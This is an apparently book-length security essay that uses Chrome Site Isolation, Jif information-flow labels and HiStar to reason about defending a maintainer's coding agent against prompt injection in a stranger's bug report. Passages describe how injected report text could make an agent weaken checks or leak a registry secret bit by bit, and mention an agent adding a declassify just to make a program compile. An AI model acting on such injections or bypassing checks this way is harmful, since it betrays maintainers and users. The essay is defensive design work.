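The maintainer could give the stranger's report to a separate model that has no tools and whose context contains only the report and fixed instructions. Like the image decoder, that model would turn one source into one output. Applying Bernstein's test means assuming that the stranger can dictate the exact output and asking what harm he could do with it.

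| Output | What the stranger gains by dictating it | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| An error code from a fixed list | The agent looks for the wrong bug | Yes |
| The name of a file in the repository | The agent looks in the wrong place | Only if the agent does no more than read the file, and the file contains none of his text |
| A summary in free text | He can address instructions to whatever model reads it | Only if no model with useful tools reads it |
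| A patch | He writes code that the library's users will run | No |

The error code passes for the same reason as the pixels. The stranger could have sent the agent after the wrong bug without an injection, by filing a false report. If the list has 32 codes, his choice among them gives him five bits of influence, and the maintainer can work out in advance what the agent would do with each code.

A file name passes only if it meets further conditions. The software must check it against the repository's list of files, because an arbitrary string could point outside the repository or contain a message to the next model. Even a valid name can be dangerous if it leads the agent to a file the stranger contributed earlier, or if the agent then edits whichever file is named.

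The summary fails in ordinary use because the stranger could control what it says. Instead of describing the crash, it could say that the maintainer wants a certain check removed. When the acting model reads the summary, a shorter version of the stranger's text is back in the same context as the maintainer's request. Experiments with split agents have measured how often attacks succeed this way. Showing the summary only to the maintainer would be safer, though it could mislead him too.

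For a patch, the stranger's control over it is the harm. A patch also can't come from a single source, because whoever writes it has to see the library's code. The maintainer could have a second model write it from the repository and the error code alone, so that the stranger decides only which kind of bug the model looks for. That might be enough for the empty configuration file, since a competent model given a code that means "crash while reading the configuration" would probably try an empty file before long. A subtler bug might be impossible to find without the stranger's description or sample file. If the agent runs the tests on that sample, an error message may quote its contents, and the acting model then reads the stranger's text.

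Bernstein's mail reader can delay its merge almost to the end because the merge only places finished lines next to each other, which a very short program can do correctly. But fixing a bug requires reading the code with the bug report in mind, so combining the two sources is much of the work. In a coding agent, the model does that work, and no short, checkable program can replace it.

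## Chrome's Site Isolation: one process for each website

The article, advertisement and video on a web page may each come from a different company, and the user may be logged in to one of them. For nearly ten years, Google's Chrome could run all of this in a single process. Its engineers then rebuilt it so that each website gets its own process. Much of the difficulty was in deciding what should count as one website.

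In Chrome's older design, a renderer process parsed pages and ran their scripts inside a sandbox, without direct access to the disk, the network or the user's devices. A more privileged browser process handled requests for that access, so an attacker who took over a renderer would have trouble installing malware. But a frame embedded in a page usually shared the page's process, even if it came from another site, according to the *Site Isolation Design Document* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. If evil.com embedded a frame from mail.com, only code inside the shared process stopped evil.com from reading the mail.

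That code enforced the Same-Origin Policy, a rule that scripts from one origin may not read another origin's data. An origin is defined by its protocol, host name and port, such as https, mail.com and 443. Many users keep their mail, bank account and work documents online, so a sandbox that protects only the computer leaves much of what they care about unprotected. Bernstein had made the same complaint about guarding root on a mail server.

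### Two attackers, and why Spectre mattered

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes two attackers. The first exploits a bug to take complete control of the renderer process. He can read everything in its memory and send the browser process forged requests, for example for another site's saved passwords or cookies (small pieces of data that keep a user logged in). The second attacker doesn't need a bug in the browser. He runs only ordinary scripts and can't forge requests, but he can also read any data in the renderer's memory.

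Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in 2018, made the second attacker realistic. A processor saves time by predicting the result of a check and continuing before the check finishes. Suppose a script requests item 5,000 of a list with ten items. The browser's code checks the number and rejects the request, but by then the processor may already have read whatever is at that position in memory and used its value to choose what to load next. The processor discards the result, but the loaded data stays in its cache, a small, fast memory. By timing its own memory accesses, the script can detect which data is in the cache and work out the forbidden value, even though the browser's check worked correctly.

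Browser makers first tried to block the attack inside the process. They reduced the precision of clocks to 20 microseconds or even a millisecond, and disabled a feature that scripts could use to build a better clock. Attackers could still build precise clocks in other ways or amplify the timing difference until a coarse clock could detect it. Browser makers also changed their JavaScript compilers to stop the processor from reading forbidden memory while running ahead. This slowed some programs by up to 15%, and new variants kept appearing. Chrome's JavaScript team concluded that the approach was impractical.

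Site Isolation assumes that a script can read everything in its own process, so it keeps valuable data out of that process. After turning it on, Chrome restored the precise clocks and removed the compiler defences. Site Isolation still relies on the operating system and the processor to keep processes apart, and some attacks related to Spectre break that separation too. Reis and colleagues rely on hardware and operating system fixes to stop those attacks.

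Site Isolation began years before Spectre as a defence against attackers who control the renderer. It also worked against Spectre, which its designers had not foreseen, because it removed other sites' data from the renderer's process instead of blocking particular ways to read it.

### Locking a process to a site

Suppose the user opens evil.com, which embeds a frame from mail.com:

1. The browser process works out the site from the page's address and assigns it a renderer process locked to evil.com. It sets the lock before the process receives any content.
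2. When the page asks for the frame, the browser process loads it in another renderer, locked to mail.com.
3. Each renderer keeps a placeholder for the frame that it doesn't hold. Through the placeholder, evil.com can still do the few things the web allows between sites, such as sending the frame a message or giving it the keyboard focus. The browser process carries these requests across.
4. Each renderer draws its own part of the page, and a separate process puts the picture together, so evil.com can't read the mail off the screen.

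Supporting embedded frames was the largest part of the work, because much of Chrome's code relied on one process being able to go through every frame on a page. Even to search a page for a word, the browser process now has to collect results from several renderers, and it must not let one site learn whether the word occurs in another site's frame.

Separate processes stop an attacker who can only read memory, as long as Chrome also keeps other sites' private data out of the attacker's process. To stop an attacker who controls a renderer, the browser process must also check every request against its own record of which site that renderer is locked to. A working renderer never requests another site's data, so the browser process can terminate one that does, much as OpenSSH's monitor exits after an improper request.

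Mistakes in these checks produced the first bypasses. *Site Isolation*, a set of conference slides by Oskov and Reis, describes a bug in IndexedDB, a database that pages can keep in the browser. The renderer filled in the origin on each request, so a hijacked renderer could enter any origin and list, read or delete that origin's databases. In another bug, a renderer gave a false origin for a document it had created in memory, and Chrome put the attacker's document into the victim's process. Google paid the finder $8,000.

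The browser process can prevent such bugs by comparing each claimed origin with the renderer's lock. Reis and colleagues also suggest giving each renderer a channel that belongs to its site, so that it has no way to request another site's data. The maintainer's monitor is already similar, because its push request has no field for a branch name.

The same rule applies to what the agent has read. The monitor fetched issue 412 itself, so it can record that the session contains a stranger's text. If the model outputs a claim that the issue did not influence its patch, the monitor should give that claim no more weight than a renderer's claim about its own origin.

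### A filter that allows when unsure

Locking each process to one site doesn't keep out all of other sites' data, because pages may load images, scripts and style sheets from other sites. Evil.com can put the address of the user's inbox in an image tag. The browser can't display the inbox as an image, but the inbox's contents would still arrive in evil.com's process, where a Spectre attack could read them.

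Chrome therefore filters responses from other sites before they enter the renderer. It blocks three formats that usually carry private data and that pages never need as images or scripts: HTML, XML and JSON. Servers often mislabel files, and many scripts are labeled as HTML, so the filter also checks the beginning of the file and blocks the file only if its content matches the label. If the content is ambiguous, the filter lets it through. Based on the label alone, the filter would have blocked 20% of responses, many of them harmless files that pages needed. With the additional check, it blocks less than 1%. For more certainty, a site can send a header telling browsers to rely on the label alone.

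The maintainer could use a similar filter to catch secrets he forgot to remove. It might block files that look like private keys and allow everything else, because test files often contain strings that resemble passwords. Like Chrome's filter, it would have to check files before they enter the exposed process, because an agent with a shell can encode a secret in so many ways that a filter on its output would be easy to defeat.

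A filter that allows content when unsure works less well against injected instructions than it does in the browser. The browser's filter inspects files from the site it protects, and an attacker usually can't rewrite those files. An attacker who writes a bug report for a coding agent to read can keep rewriting it until the filter accepts it.

### Why Chrome chose sites instead of origins

A site is a protocol plus a registered domain name. For example, the origin https://bar.foo.example.com:8000 belongs to the site https://example.com, along with every other HTTPS origin under example.com. The Same-Origin Policy separates origins, so it was natural to give each origin its own process, as several earlier research browsers had done.

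Reis and colleagues chose to isolate sites rather than origins because of an old feature called document.domain. A script on chat.example.com could set this value to example.com. If a page on shop.example.com did the same, the two pages could read and change each other's contents directly. Pages with such access have to share a process, because two processes that changed the same objects at once would corrupt or block each other. Up to 13.4% of page loads changed their origin in this way, and isolating each origin could have broken them.

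The choice also affected pages that never set the value. Chrome picks a process before a page's scripts run, and any page might set the value later, so Chrome used the coarser unit for all of them. *Intent to Ship* (Vogelheim, 2021), a proposal to change the default, reported that only 0.05% of page views used the feature to gain access that they would not otherwise have had. The 13.4% figure also includes pages that set the value without gaining anything from it, so the two figures don't measure a decline.

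Isolating by site left origins within a site exposed to each other. An attacker who could run scripts on forum.example.com might use Spectre to read data from accounts.example.com whenever the two shared a process. Many sites also put untrusted material in restricted frames to keep it away from their other pages, but in 2019 Chrome still ran those frames in the same process as the other pages if they came from the same site. Desktop Chromium has since moved them to separate processes, according to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*.

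Google changed the unit in two steps. Vogelheim proposed disabling document.domain by default without changing the number of processes. A site that still needed the feature could keep it by sending a header. Once pages had adapted, Chrome could split the processes without breaking the pages again. Even the first step worried the developers who reviewed the proposal, especially because companies' internal software is hard to survey from outside. Chromium has since adopted the new default.

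The second step took until 2025. Google's *Chrome 141 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2025) announce that desktop Chrome is gradually moving to one process per origin, by default only on devices with at least 4 gigabytes of memory. Chromium's documentation still lists origin isolation as optional, so the move may be incomplete. Microsoft Edge has the same setting but leaves it off by default. Chrome for Android still isolates only some sites, mainly those where users log in, and only on devices with about 2 gigabytes of memory or more. Chrome for iOS isolates none, because it uses Apple's browser engine, which doesn't support site isolation.

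### What it cost and what it achieved

Site Isolation took five years, and about 350 people added or changed around 450,000 lines of code in 9,000 files. OpenSSH had needed about 4,000 lines for its privilege separation. The difference comes partly from Chrome's size and partly from the number of features that had been designed for a single process.

The cost to users was much smaller. In October 2018, Reis and colleagues compared equal groups of Chrome users on Windows, with and without Site Isolation:

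| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median user | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Total memory, 25th percentile | 353 MB | 398 MB |
| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time until a page shows its first content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same, when going back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

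Memory use rose by only 9–13%, although the number of processes rose by about half, because each process had less to do. Frames from the same site could also share a process across tabs. Across all navigations, the delay before the first content grew by at most 2.25%, because Chrome started each new process while it waited for the network and kept a spare one ready. Going back or forward slowed down more, because those pages often come from the cache, which leaves no network wait during which to start a process. The overhead was higher in tests of single pages with nothing else open, and one page with ten processes used 89% more memory.

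To estimate the benefit, Reis and colleagues looked through the bugs reported for Chrome from 2014 to 2018 and found 94 that let an attacker read documents from other origins. They argue that Site Isolation blocks such bugs by construction. They don't describe testing each one, and Site Isolation would not block a bug that works between two origins of the same site.

Reports of such bugs fell from nine in the six months before the launch to two in the six months after it. If nothing had changed, a drop at least this large would happen about 3% of the time, so it was probably not luck. Site Isolation makes renderer bugs less useful but doesn't remove them, so bug hunters may have looked for something more rewarding. The drop is therefore indirect evidence that the defence worked. After the launch, Google also received reports of 14 bugs that exposed other sites' images or media, which the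 design had never isolated.

Google released the design in stages. In version 56, Chrome separated web content from the pages of extensions, the add-ons that users install. This boundary was valuable because extensions have more power than web pages, and it affected only about 1% of page loads. Version 63 let companies choose sites to isolate, and their use of it led to at least 24 early bug reports. Chrome turned on Site Isolation for every site on desktop in version 67 (May 2018) and a limited form on Android in version 77 (September 2019). By then, the desktop version also defended against attackers who controlled the renderer.

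The maintainer could begin in the same way, with the boundary that gives the most protection for the least disruption. He rarely publishes releases, so he could first move the release script and the registry secret to a separate account or machine. On Android, where Chromium isolates only some sites, a process locked to one site may access only that site's data, but Chromium must also prevent the shared processes from accessing an isolated site's data. Similarly, the maintainer would need to prevent ordinary agent sessions from reading the secret, as well as confine the release job.

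### Role markers and separation inside one process

Before Site Isolation, Chrome held two sites' data in the memory of one process and relied on code in that process to treat each site's data differently. Developers likewise rely on a model to treat the maintainer's text differently from the stranger's, with role markers to label each. In both cases, the mechanism that processes both parties' data is also supposed to keep that data separate.

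The defences are also similar. Coarser clocks and compiler changes blocked known ways of using Spectre, but attackers found others. Training against injections and adding probes likewise reduce attacks that resemble known ones, but a determined attacker can search for attacks that still work. The lesson from Chrome would be to assume that a stranger's text can affect everything the model does, and to keep the registry secret out of the model's reach.

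This analogy is limited in several ways. The Same-Origin Policy is an exact rule that bug-free code fully enforces, apart from leaks through the hardware, whereas role markers only make it likely that the model will treat the two texts differently. But training has made injections much rarer, while browser makers could not change their users' processors. The success of Spectre is therefore weak evidence about how much training can reduce injections.

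Spectre also does a different kind of harm from prompt injection, because it reads data but can't make the browser do anything. An injected instruction makes the model issue commands, so its author is more like an attacker who controls a renderer and forges requests. A split agent would need to check the exposed part's requests as well as limit what that part can read.

The difference that matters most for the maintainer is that splitting the context takes away information the model needs. Evil.com still works without the contents of mail.com, because it was never supposed to have them, but a model that receives only the maintainer's half of the context doesn't know what the bug is.

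### What is the unit in a repository?

A repository has several candidates for the role that sites play in Chrome:

| Unit | In its favour | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| File | The operating system can already control access to it | One file may contain lines by many people |
| Author | It matches the distinction between the maintainer and strangers | Unless a commit is signed, its author field can contain any name |
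| Issue | The monitor can start a new session for each one | Anyone may comment on somebody else's issue |
| Dependency | It has its own publisher and version number | The agent's tests run its code alongside the library's |

Like sites, issues are easy to recognise but somewhat too coarse as units of isolation. If the maintainer runs one session per issue, a hostile report in issue 413 can't affect the fix for issue 412. But an attacker can still comment on issue 412, beneath an honest stranger's report, much as an attacker on one origin could attack another origin of the same site. The monitor could pass on only the original report, but the session would then miss any comment in which the reporter explains how to reproduce the crash.

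The fix crosses boundaries whichever unit the maintainer chooses. Suppose the parser passes the configuration file to an outside library, which returns nothing when the file is empty, and the parser then crashes because it expects a list of settings. To find the cause, the model has to consider the stranger's description, the maintainer's parser and the library's behaviour together, because none of them shows the mistake alone.

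Most web pages don't need direct access to documents from other origins. The Same-Origin Policy kept sites from reading each other's documents long before Chrome gave them separate processes, and sites already communicated through short messages. Site Isolation mostly strengthened this existing boundary. The exceptions were pages that used document.domain to access documents on other subdomains of the same site, which forced Chrome to isolate whole sites rather than individual origins. Almost every task in a repository resembles those pages because it needs direct access to files that a boundary might separate.

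Chromium's designers first looked for the smallest group of documents that they couldn't split between processes. The maintainer can do the same for a bug fix. The group probably includes the issue, the relevant code, its tests and the dependencies they use. It doesn't include the registry secret, other people's issues, the maintainer's mail or his other repositories. The monitor can set the group before the model reads anything and refuse access to everything else.

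Some fixes will need access to more issues, perhaps because two issues describe the same bug. He could keep the narrow group as the default, let a session request an exception, and count how many fixes need one. The history of document.domain suggests that this is better than giving every session access to all issues. Starting with a narrow default is easier than narrowing it later, when scripts and habits rely on the broader access. Chrome, for example, needed more than seven years after launching Site Isolation on desktop to begin moving from sites to origins.

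A well-chosen boundary around a session protects everything outside it, but the stranger's report and the maintainer's code are both inside. If the patch weakens a check, the boundary doesn't reveal whether the report caused it. To find out, the system would have to track the data as the program combines it.

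## Jif: labels with owners, and rules for releasing data

Jif extends Java with labels that have owners. Its compiler follows data through a program and rejects the program if the data could reach somebody who isn't allowed to have it. Myers and Liskov introduced the labels in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997) so that several parties could use one program without trusting each other. The language followed two years later, at first under the name JFlow.

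*Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) gives the example of Bob, who wants a program called WebTax to fill in his tax form. Bob doesn't want WebTax to pass on his income, and the firm behind WebTax doesn't want to reveal its database of ways to save tax. File permissions can't satisfy both, because they control which programs may open Bob's file but not where the contents go once WebTax has opened it. The maintainer has the same problem with any secret his agent may read.

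### Each owner states a policy

A label in this model is a set of policies. Each policy has an owner and a list of readers, so {Alice: Bob, Carol} means Alice owns the data and lets Bob and Carol read it. In Jif, the owner always counts as a reader too. The empty label {} has no policies, so anyone may read data that carries it.

Suppose Alice supplies a company's sales figure with the label {Alice: Bob, Carol}, and Dave supplies its costs with the label {Dave: Carol}. A program subtracts one from the other to get the profit. The profit keeps both policies:

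{Alice: Bob, Carol; Dave: Carol}

A principal may read the profit only if every policy allows it, so the effective readers are the intersection of the two lists:

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Dave, Carol} = {Carol}

Alice may not read the profit, although she supplied one of the two numbers. This is the right result, because she could subtract the profit from her sales figure and learn Dave's costs.

As with the two-value labels, data may move only to a destination whose label is at least as restrictive. For every policy on the data, the destination needs a policy with no additional readers and the same owner, or an owner who can act for the original one. The model uses this ability to act for others to represent managers and groups. The profit may therefore go into a file labelled {Alice: Carol; Dave: Carol}, but not into one labelled {Alice: Bob, Carol}, because the second label has no policy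 owned by Dave.

Owners can relax their own policies, but nobody else's:

| Change to the profit's label | New label | Who may read the profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | {Alice: Bob, Carol; Dave: Carol} | Carol |
| Dave adds Bob as a reader | {Alice: Bob, Carol; Dave: Bob, Carol} | Bob and Carol |
| Alice removes her policy | {Dave: Carol} | Carol and Dave |
| Both remove their policies | {} | Anyone |

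A label that stored only the two owners and the one effective reader would be simpler, but if Dave wanted to let Bob read the profit, the system could not determine whether Alice had already agreed. Earlier systems did not need this information because they left all declassification to one party that everybody had to trust.

Ownership would also be useful in a repository. Suppose a company privately sends the maintainer a configuration file that crashes his parser and lists the company's servers. He could label it {company: maintainer}. An agent might reasonably try to copy the file into the library's public tests, and the maintainer might approve, but his approval covers only his own policies, and this one belongs to the company. The two-value labels from the first section would mark the file only as *secret*, without showing whose permission is needed to release it.

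### Checking the program before it runs

Jif attaches a label to each variable's type. In this fragment, {maintainer:} is a policy with no readers besides its owner:

```
int{maintainer:} secret;
int{} note;
int{} done;

note = secret;        // rejected
note = 0;             // accepted
if (secret == 7) {
    note = 1;         // rejected
}
done = 1;             // accepted
```

The first assignment is an explicit flow, because it copies the secret into a variable that anyone may read. The compiler compares the two labels and rejects the assignment.

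The assignment inside the braces is an implicit flow. It copies only the constant 1, but `note` ends up as 1 if the secret is 7 and 0 otherwise. A program with a test for every possible value could publish the whole secret this way without copying it.

To catch implicit flows, the compiler gives every statement a program-counter label, which covers whatever somebody could learn from the fact that the statement ran. This label is {} at the start of the fragment and {maintainer:} inside the braces, because the program gets there only if the secret is 7. Every value computed there gets at least that label, even a constant, so the compiler rejects the assignment of 1 to a public variable. *JFlow* (Myers, 1999) explains that the program-counter label returns to {} after the closing brace. The program reaches the last line whatever the secret is, so reaching it reveals nothing about the secret.

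Checking labels only while the program runs would work badly here. If the system stopped the program at the forbidden assignment, it would stop only when the secret was 7, so anyone watching could tell whether the secret was 7. The system could instead restrict everything the program writes after testing the secret, but Myers and Liskov considered this too restrictive to be practical. A compiler can examine both paths before the program runs, so rejecting the program reveals nothing about the secret's value.

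The compiler infers the labels of most local variables, and its output is an ordinary Java program that runs at nearly normal speed. Jif leaves a few checks until the program runs. A bank's program, for example, may handle accounts whose owners aren't known when it is compiled. The compiler also verifies that the results of these checks don't leak anything.

The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can learn from timing, and it depends on the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. When Myers and Liskov published in 2000, nobody had yet proved that the full language enforced noninterference.

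### Who may release data, and who may influence the release

These rules alone would forbid a login program, because it has to tell a stranger whether his password is right, and the answer depends on the stored password. In the Jif version, the result of the comparison carries a policy owned by root, and a `declassify` expression removes that policy. The compiler allows this because the method that checks the password declares that it runs with root's authority. Nobody can install such a method without root's permission. The method needs only three annotations beyond ordinary Java: the declaration of authority, the `declassify` expression and a label on the stored passwords.

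The login program still leaks a little. With a million equally likely passwords, the answer to one guess reveals about 0.00002 bits on average. The programmer has to decide whether that is acceptable, because the label rules can't determine it.

Code can weaken a policy only if it has the authority of that policy's owner. WebTax's finished tax form carries both Bob's policy and the firm's, so at first nobody may read it. A short routine at the end removes the firm's policy, and Bob can then read his form. Only that routine needs the firm's authority, so a bug elsewhere in WebTax can't release the database. The maintainer's monitor limits authority over the token in a similar way.

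Each policy in an integrity label lists writers instead of readers, and is its owner's guarantee that nobody else has influenced the data. The label {maintainer: maintainer} on the main branch would mean that only the maintainer has influenced it. Combining data adds writers, so anything computed from the main branch and the stranger's report has at best the label {maintainer: maintainer, stranger}. Endorsement, the counterpart of declassification, removes a writer from a guarantee or adds a new guarantee, and it needs the authority of the guarantee's owner.

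With only two levels, the same checker can enforce either secrecy or integrity. Banerjee and Naumann's *History-based Access Control and Secure Information Flow* suggests reading the levels H and L, normally "high" and "low", as "hacked" and "licensed". In either case, data must not flow from H to L. But integrity also depends on the program, because a function that is supposed to add two numbers might do something else. Myers and Liskov therefore give each function an integrity label, which applies to everything it computes. By this rule, a model's developer is one of the writers of all the model's outputs, even when the context contains no text from strangers.

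The owner's authority doesn't make a release safe if an attacker can direct how the program uses that authority. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed robust declassification to address this. A release is robust if supplying data or code to the program doesn't help an attacker tell apart any two secrets that they couldn't tell apart just by watching it. The attacker must therefore have no influence over what the program releases or whether it releases anything.

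In the first section, the maintainer let the pull request state whether the registry had accepted a test upload. If the monitor runs that test once at the start of every session, the release is robust. If the agent can request the test after reading the bug report, a stranger may influence whether the release happens. Letting the agent choose the test would be worse, because the stranger could have it check whether the secret begins with a certain letter, then continue letter by letter.

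Strict robustness would again forbid the login program, because the stranger chooses the guess and so influences what the answer reveals. A weaker version, qualified robustness, lets the guess affect the release once the program has endorsed it. Even strict robustness doesn't limit how much a program reveals. A program that always publishes the entire secret is robust, because no attacker can make it reveal more.

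Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the many proposed rules by four questions. For the registry secret, the maintainer might answer them like this:

| Question | The maintainer's rule |
|---|---|
| What may the program release? | Whether the registry accepted the secret, and nothing else about it |
| Who controls the release? | The maintainer, without influence from the bug report |
| Where in the system may it happen? | In the monitor's upload test |
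| When may it happen? | Once per session, before the agent reads the issue |

A rule that limits only one aspect of a release, such as what data may be released, can still let an attacker learn a secret. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may log four digits of a customer's card number at each purchase. If the attacker can choose which four digits are logged, four purchases are enough to reveal a 16-digit number.

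### A poker game and an email program

The most detailed evidence on how Jif works in practice comes from *Security-Typed Languages for Implementation of Cryptographic Protocols* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2005). They wrote a program for "mental poker", in which players use cryptography to deal cards over a network without a trusted dealer. The program had 4,500 lines, while the largest earlier programs they knew of in security-typed languages had 500 and 800.

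One graduate student did all the programming. Not counting time learning Jif, he spent about 60 hours writing a version in ordinary Java, 150 hours converting it to Jif, and another 80 hours making the players run as separate processes. Labelling the program took two and a half times as long as writing it. It also exposed places where the Java version might leak information, mostly through run-time errors. If a calculation divides by a secret number, for example, the caller can learn from an error that the number was zero. It wasn't obvious how anyone could exploit these leaks.

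The main class had 14 release points, in four groups:

| What the program releases | Release points | Why the release is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Public keys and parameters | 2 | They were never secret, but the program stores them together with secret data |
| Signatures, set-up data and encrypted cards | 8 | The cryptography protects the secrets behind them |
| Whether a decryption succeeded | 1 | Other players learn of a failure but get no details |
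| Secret keys and shuffles | 3 | After the game, players need them to check for cheating |

The release points reduce what a reviewer has to read, because confidential data can leave the program only through them if the compiler and the library descriptions are correct. At most release points, the programmer is stating something the compiler can't determine, such as that an encrypted card is safe to send, rather than deciding that data is no longer secret.

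The last group caused the most trouble because a player who reveals his key during the game reveals his cards, and programmers had no way to specify in Jif when a release may happen. Askarov and Sabelfeld built a "seal", a flag that the program can change only once. After the program has released the keys and the flag has changed, any attempt to continue the game causes an error. They designed this run-time check themselves, so it lacks the compiler's guarantee.

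Hicks, Ahmadizadeh and McDaniel's *From Languages to Systems* (2006) describes their email program JPmail as the first real-world application in a language of this kind. It reports that Jif could control the flows inside the program, but that the researchers needed additional tools, services and language extensions to state and enforce the application's policies. Researchers at Cornell later used Jif for Civitas, an electronic voting system. All three programs came from researchers and had unusually strict security requirements, which probably made the extra work easier to justify.

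### Why Jif remained a research language

The work of adding labels is the most obvious explanation. A company can justify spending 150 hours to convert a program that guards valuable keys, but few companies would spend time at that rate on a browser. Still, one student's hours on one program are weak evidence, and the compiler already infers many of the labels. Researchers have since automated more of the work for programs that run in a protected area of the processor. The programmer marks the secrets and the places where data may enter or leave the protected area, and a tool generates the Jif program.

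Coding agents could further reduce the work of labeling programs. If an agent adds inconsistent labels, the compiler rejects them, so a person doesn't need to check each one. Someone would still have to review the labels on inputs and outputs, and every release point, because an agent that can't get a program to compile could add a `declassify`.

Libraries are a harder problem because Jif programs use existing Java libraries, whose code the Jif compiler doesn't check. Somebody has to describe each library function's flows, and the compiler relies on that description. Askarov and Sabelfeld found a wrong description in Jif's own distribution. It omitted that Java's standard function for copying arrays changes the destination array, so a program could copy a secret array into a public one and still compile. A single wrong description can undo careful labelling elsewhere, and most modern programs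 consist largely of library code.

The policies are difficult too. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg wrote in *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement* that developers rarely used static checking of information flow, partly because of its cost and partly because noninterference forbids flows that programs need. In their example, a clinic may send an insurer a patient's diagnosis but not the doctor's notes. The diagnosis must come from the latest version of the record, after a doctor has committed to it. The clinic must first log the release, and both the bookkeeper and the insurer's representative must have valid credentials. The release is one assignment in the program, but checking all its conditions required program verification in addition to labels.

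Frequent exceptions to the rules make this worse, because each one needs a justification that the compiler can't check. Fourteen exceptions are manageable, but reviewers of a program with thousands would probably start approving them by habit.

Later systems eased some of these problems. Jif 3.0 added support for web applications, where users and their permissions change while the program runs. Paragon, another extension of Java, can express rules about when data may be released by making a flow depend on an earlier event, such as a payment. Chalmers' *ParaJPMail* is a Paragon version of the JPmail program in which users specify the policies. HiStar instead checks labels at run time in the operating system, so programmers don't need a special language.

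These improvements didn't make such languages common, which suggests that annotation work was not the main obstacle. The policies and who has to do the work probably mattered more. Chrome's engineers spent years on Site Isolation, but it protected most websites without any work by their developers. Jif requires work from every program's developer, and users can't easily see the benefit.

### Endorsing the patch

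The registry secret fits Jif's rules well. Its label is {maintainer:}, a pull request is an output labelled {}, and fixing the crash never requires moving data from the secret to the pull request. If the secret stays out of the agent's context, the maintainer doesn't need to declassify anything.

Integrity is different because the stranger's report has to influence the patch, which strict noninterference forbids. The maintainer could avoid the conflict by listing strangers as permitted writers of the main branch, but then the label would no longer keep anything out. He therefore needs endorsement for every bug a stranger reports.

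He can endorse at two points. If a separate model reduces the report to an error code from a fixed list, he can endorse the error code before the acting model sees it. The choice of error code is an implicit flow from the stranger, but a very small one. Whatever the acting model then does with the error code and the repository can count as trusted with respect to the stranger. This works only for bugs that an error code can describe.

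For other bugs, the maintainer has to endorse the finished patch, and the four questions help to define that step. The endorsement should require the maintainer's own authority and cover one exact version of the patch, which the monitor can identify by its hash. The monitor should apply the endorsement when it merges the patch, after the tests have passed and the maintainer has read the changes.

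The weak part is relying on the maintainer to read each patch. The poker program's 14 release points each needed to be justified only once, because the same justification held for every game. A fixed rule for error codes also needs only one justification. But each patch contains new code, so the maintainer has to decide again whether it does only what it should. If an agent produces twenty patches a day, the maintainer has to make twenty such decisions, and labels don't make them easier.

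### No program text for the compiler

Jif is precise because its compiler can determine from the program text where a branch on the secret begins and ends, so it restricts only the statements inside the branch. A language model has no comparable structure, since its weights are the same for every task and nothing in them marks where the report's influence on the output ends.

A compiler could treat the model as Jif treats a library function whose code it can't check. To be safe, it would have to assume, as in the first section, that everything in the context affects every output. This is very close to the approach that Myers and Liskov rejected as too restrictive, in which reading a secret affects everything the program writes afterward.

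If the library were written in Jif, the compiler could check whether the patch leaks data belonging to the library's users. That check would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the stranger had influenced the patch, because the same code could come from the maintainer's own idea or from an injected instruction.

Jif is better suited to the software around the model. The monitor is an ordinary program that handles the token, and a compiler could verify that the token never enters the text the monitor sends to the model. Labelling a 500-line monitor would take about 17 hours at the rate achieved for the poker game. The compiler could also keep labels on the issue, the repository and the company's private file until the monitor puts them into the context. After that, the smallest unit the maintainer can safely label is one complete run of the model, together with everything it has read.

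## HiStar: labels enforced by the operating system

Jif can check only programs written in Jif. Fixing a bug involves a shell, a compiler, a test runner and other people's libraries, and the maintainer can't rewrite all of them in Jif. HiStar, a research operating system, puts the checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program's access to files, memory and the network, whatever language the program is written in. Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues presented HiStar in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (2006). Their 2011 article of the same title used a simpler notation for HiStar's labels.

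### Categories and their owners

A HiStar program can read or change only six kinds of kernel object, including segments (which serve as files), threads (running sequences of instructions) and network devices. Each object has a label, which is a set of categories. Secrecy categories, written with a small *r* for "read", limit where data can go, and integrity categories, written with a *w* for "write", limit where it can come from.

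Any thread can create a category, and that thread is at first the category's only owner. Owners can ignore the category's restrictions and share ownership with other threads. HiStar has no equivalent of root, so an administrator can't read a user's files unless the user grants ownership of the category that protects them. The administrator can still delete the files to free up space.

Data may flow from object A to object B if two conditions hold:

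- every secrecy category in A's label is also in B's label
- every integrity category in B's label is also in A's label

When a thread reads or writes, the kernel ignores the categories the thread owns when it compares the labels. Owning one category gives the thread no power over any other.

### A virus scanner that can't leak

ClamAV is an open-source virus scanner with over 40,000 lines of code. It must read a user's private files, and it starts many helper programs to decode them. It also needs updates at short notice, so nobody could audit every version in time. Attackers could exploit flaws in several well-known scanners to take control of them, and a hijacked scanner has access to the user's private files.

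On Linux, a hijacked scanner could send the files over the network itself, or trick a mail server on the same machine into sending them. It could also write them to the shared temporary directory, where the program that downloads new virus definitions could pick them up and encode them in the order or timing of its requests. The scanner could also signal that program by locking different parts of the virus database. Running the scanner under its own account in a restricted directory blocks some of these routes, but it takes privileged code to set up and may break the helpers.

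On HiStar, the user's private files have the label {*uᵣ*, *u_w*}, and the user owns both categories. A 110-line program called wrap owns *uᵣ*. It starts the scanner with the label {*uᵣ*} and no ownership. The network and the user's terminal have the empty label, ∅. The kernel then decides as follows:

| Attempted flow | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Private file {*uᵣ*, *u_w*} to scanner {*uᵣ*} | The scanner has *uᵣ* and requires no integrity category | Permitted |
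| Scanner {*uᵣ*} to network ∅ | The network lacks *uᵣ* | Refused |
| Scanner {*uᵣ*} to private file {*uᵣ*, *u_w*} | The scanner lacks *u_w* | Refused |
| Scanner {*uᵣ*} to wrap ∅ | wrap owns *uᵣ*, so the kernel disregards it | Permitted |

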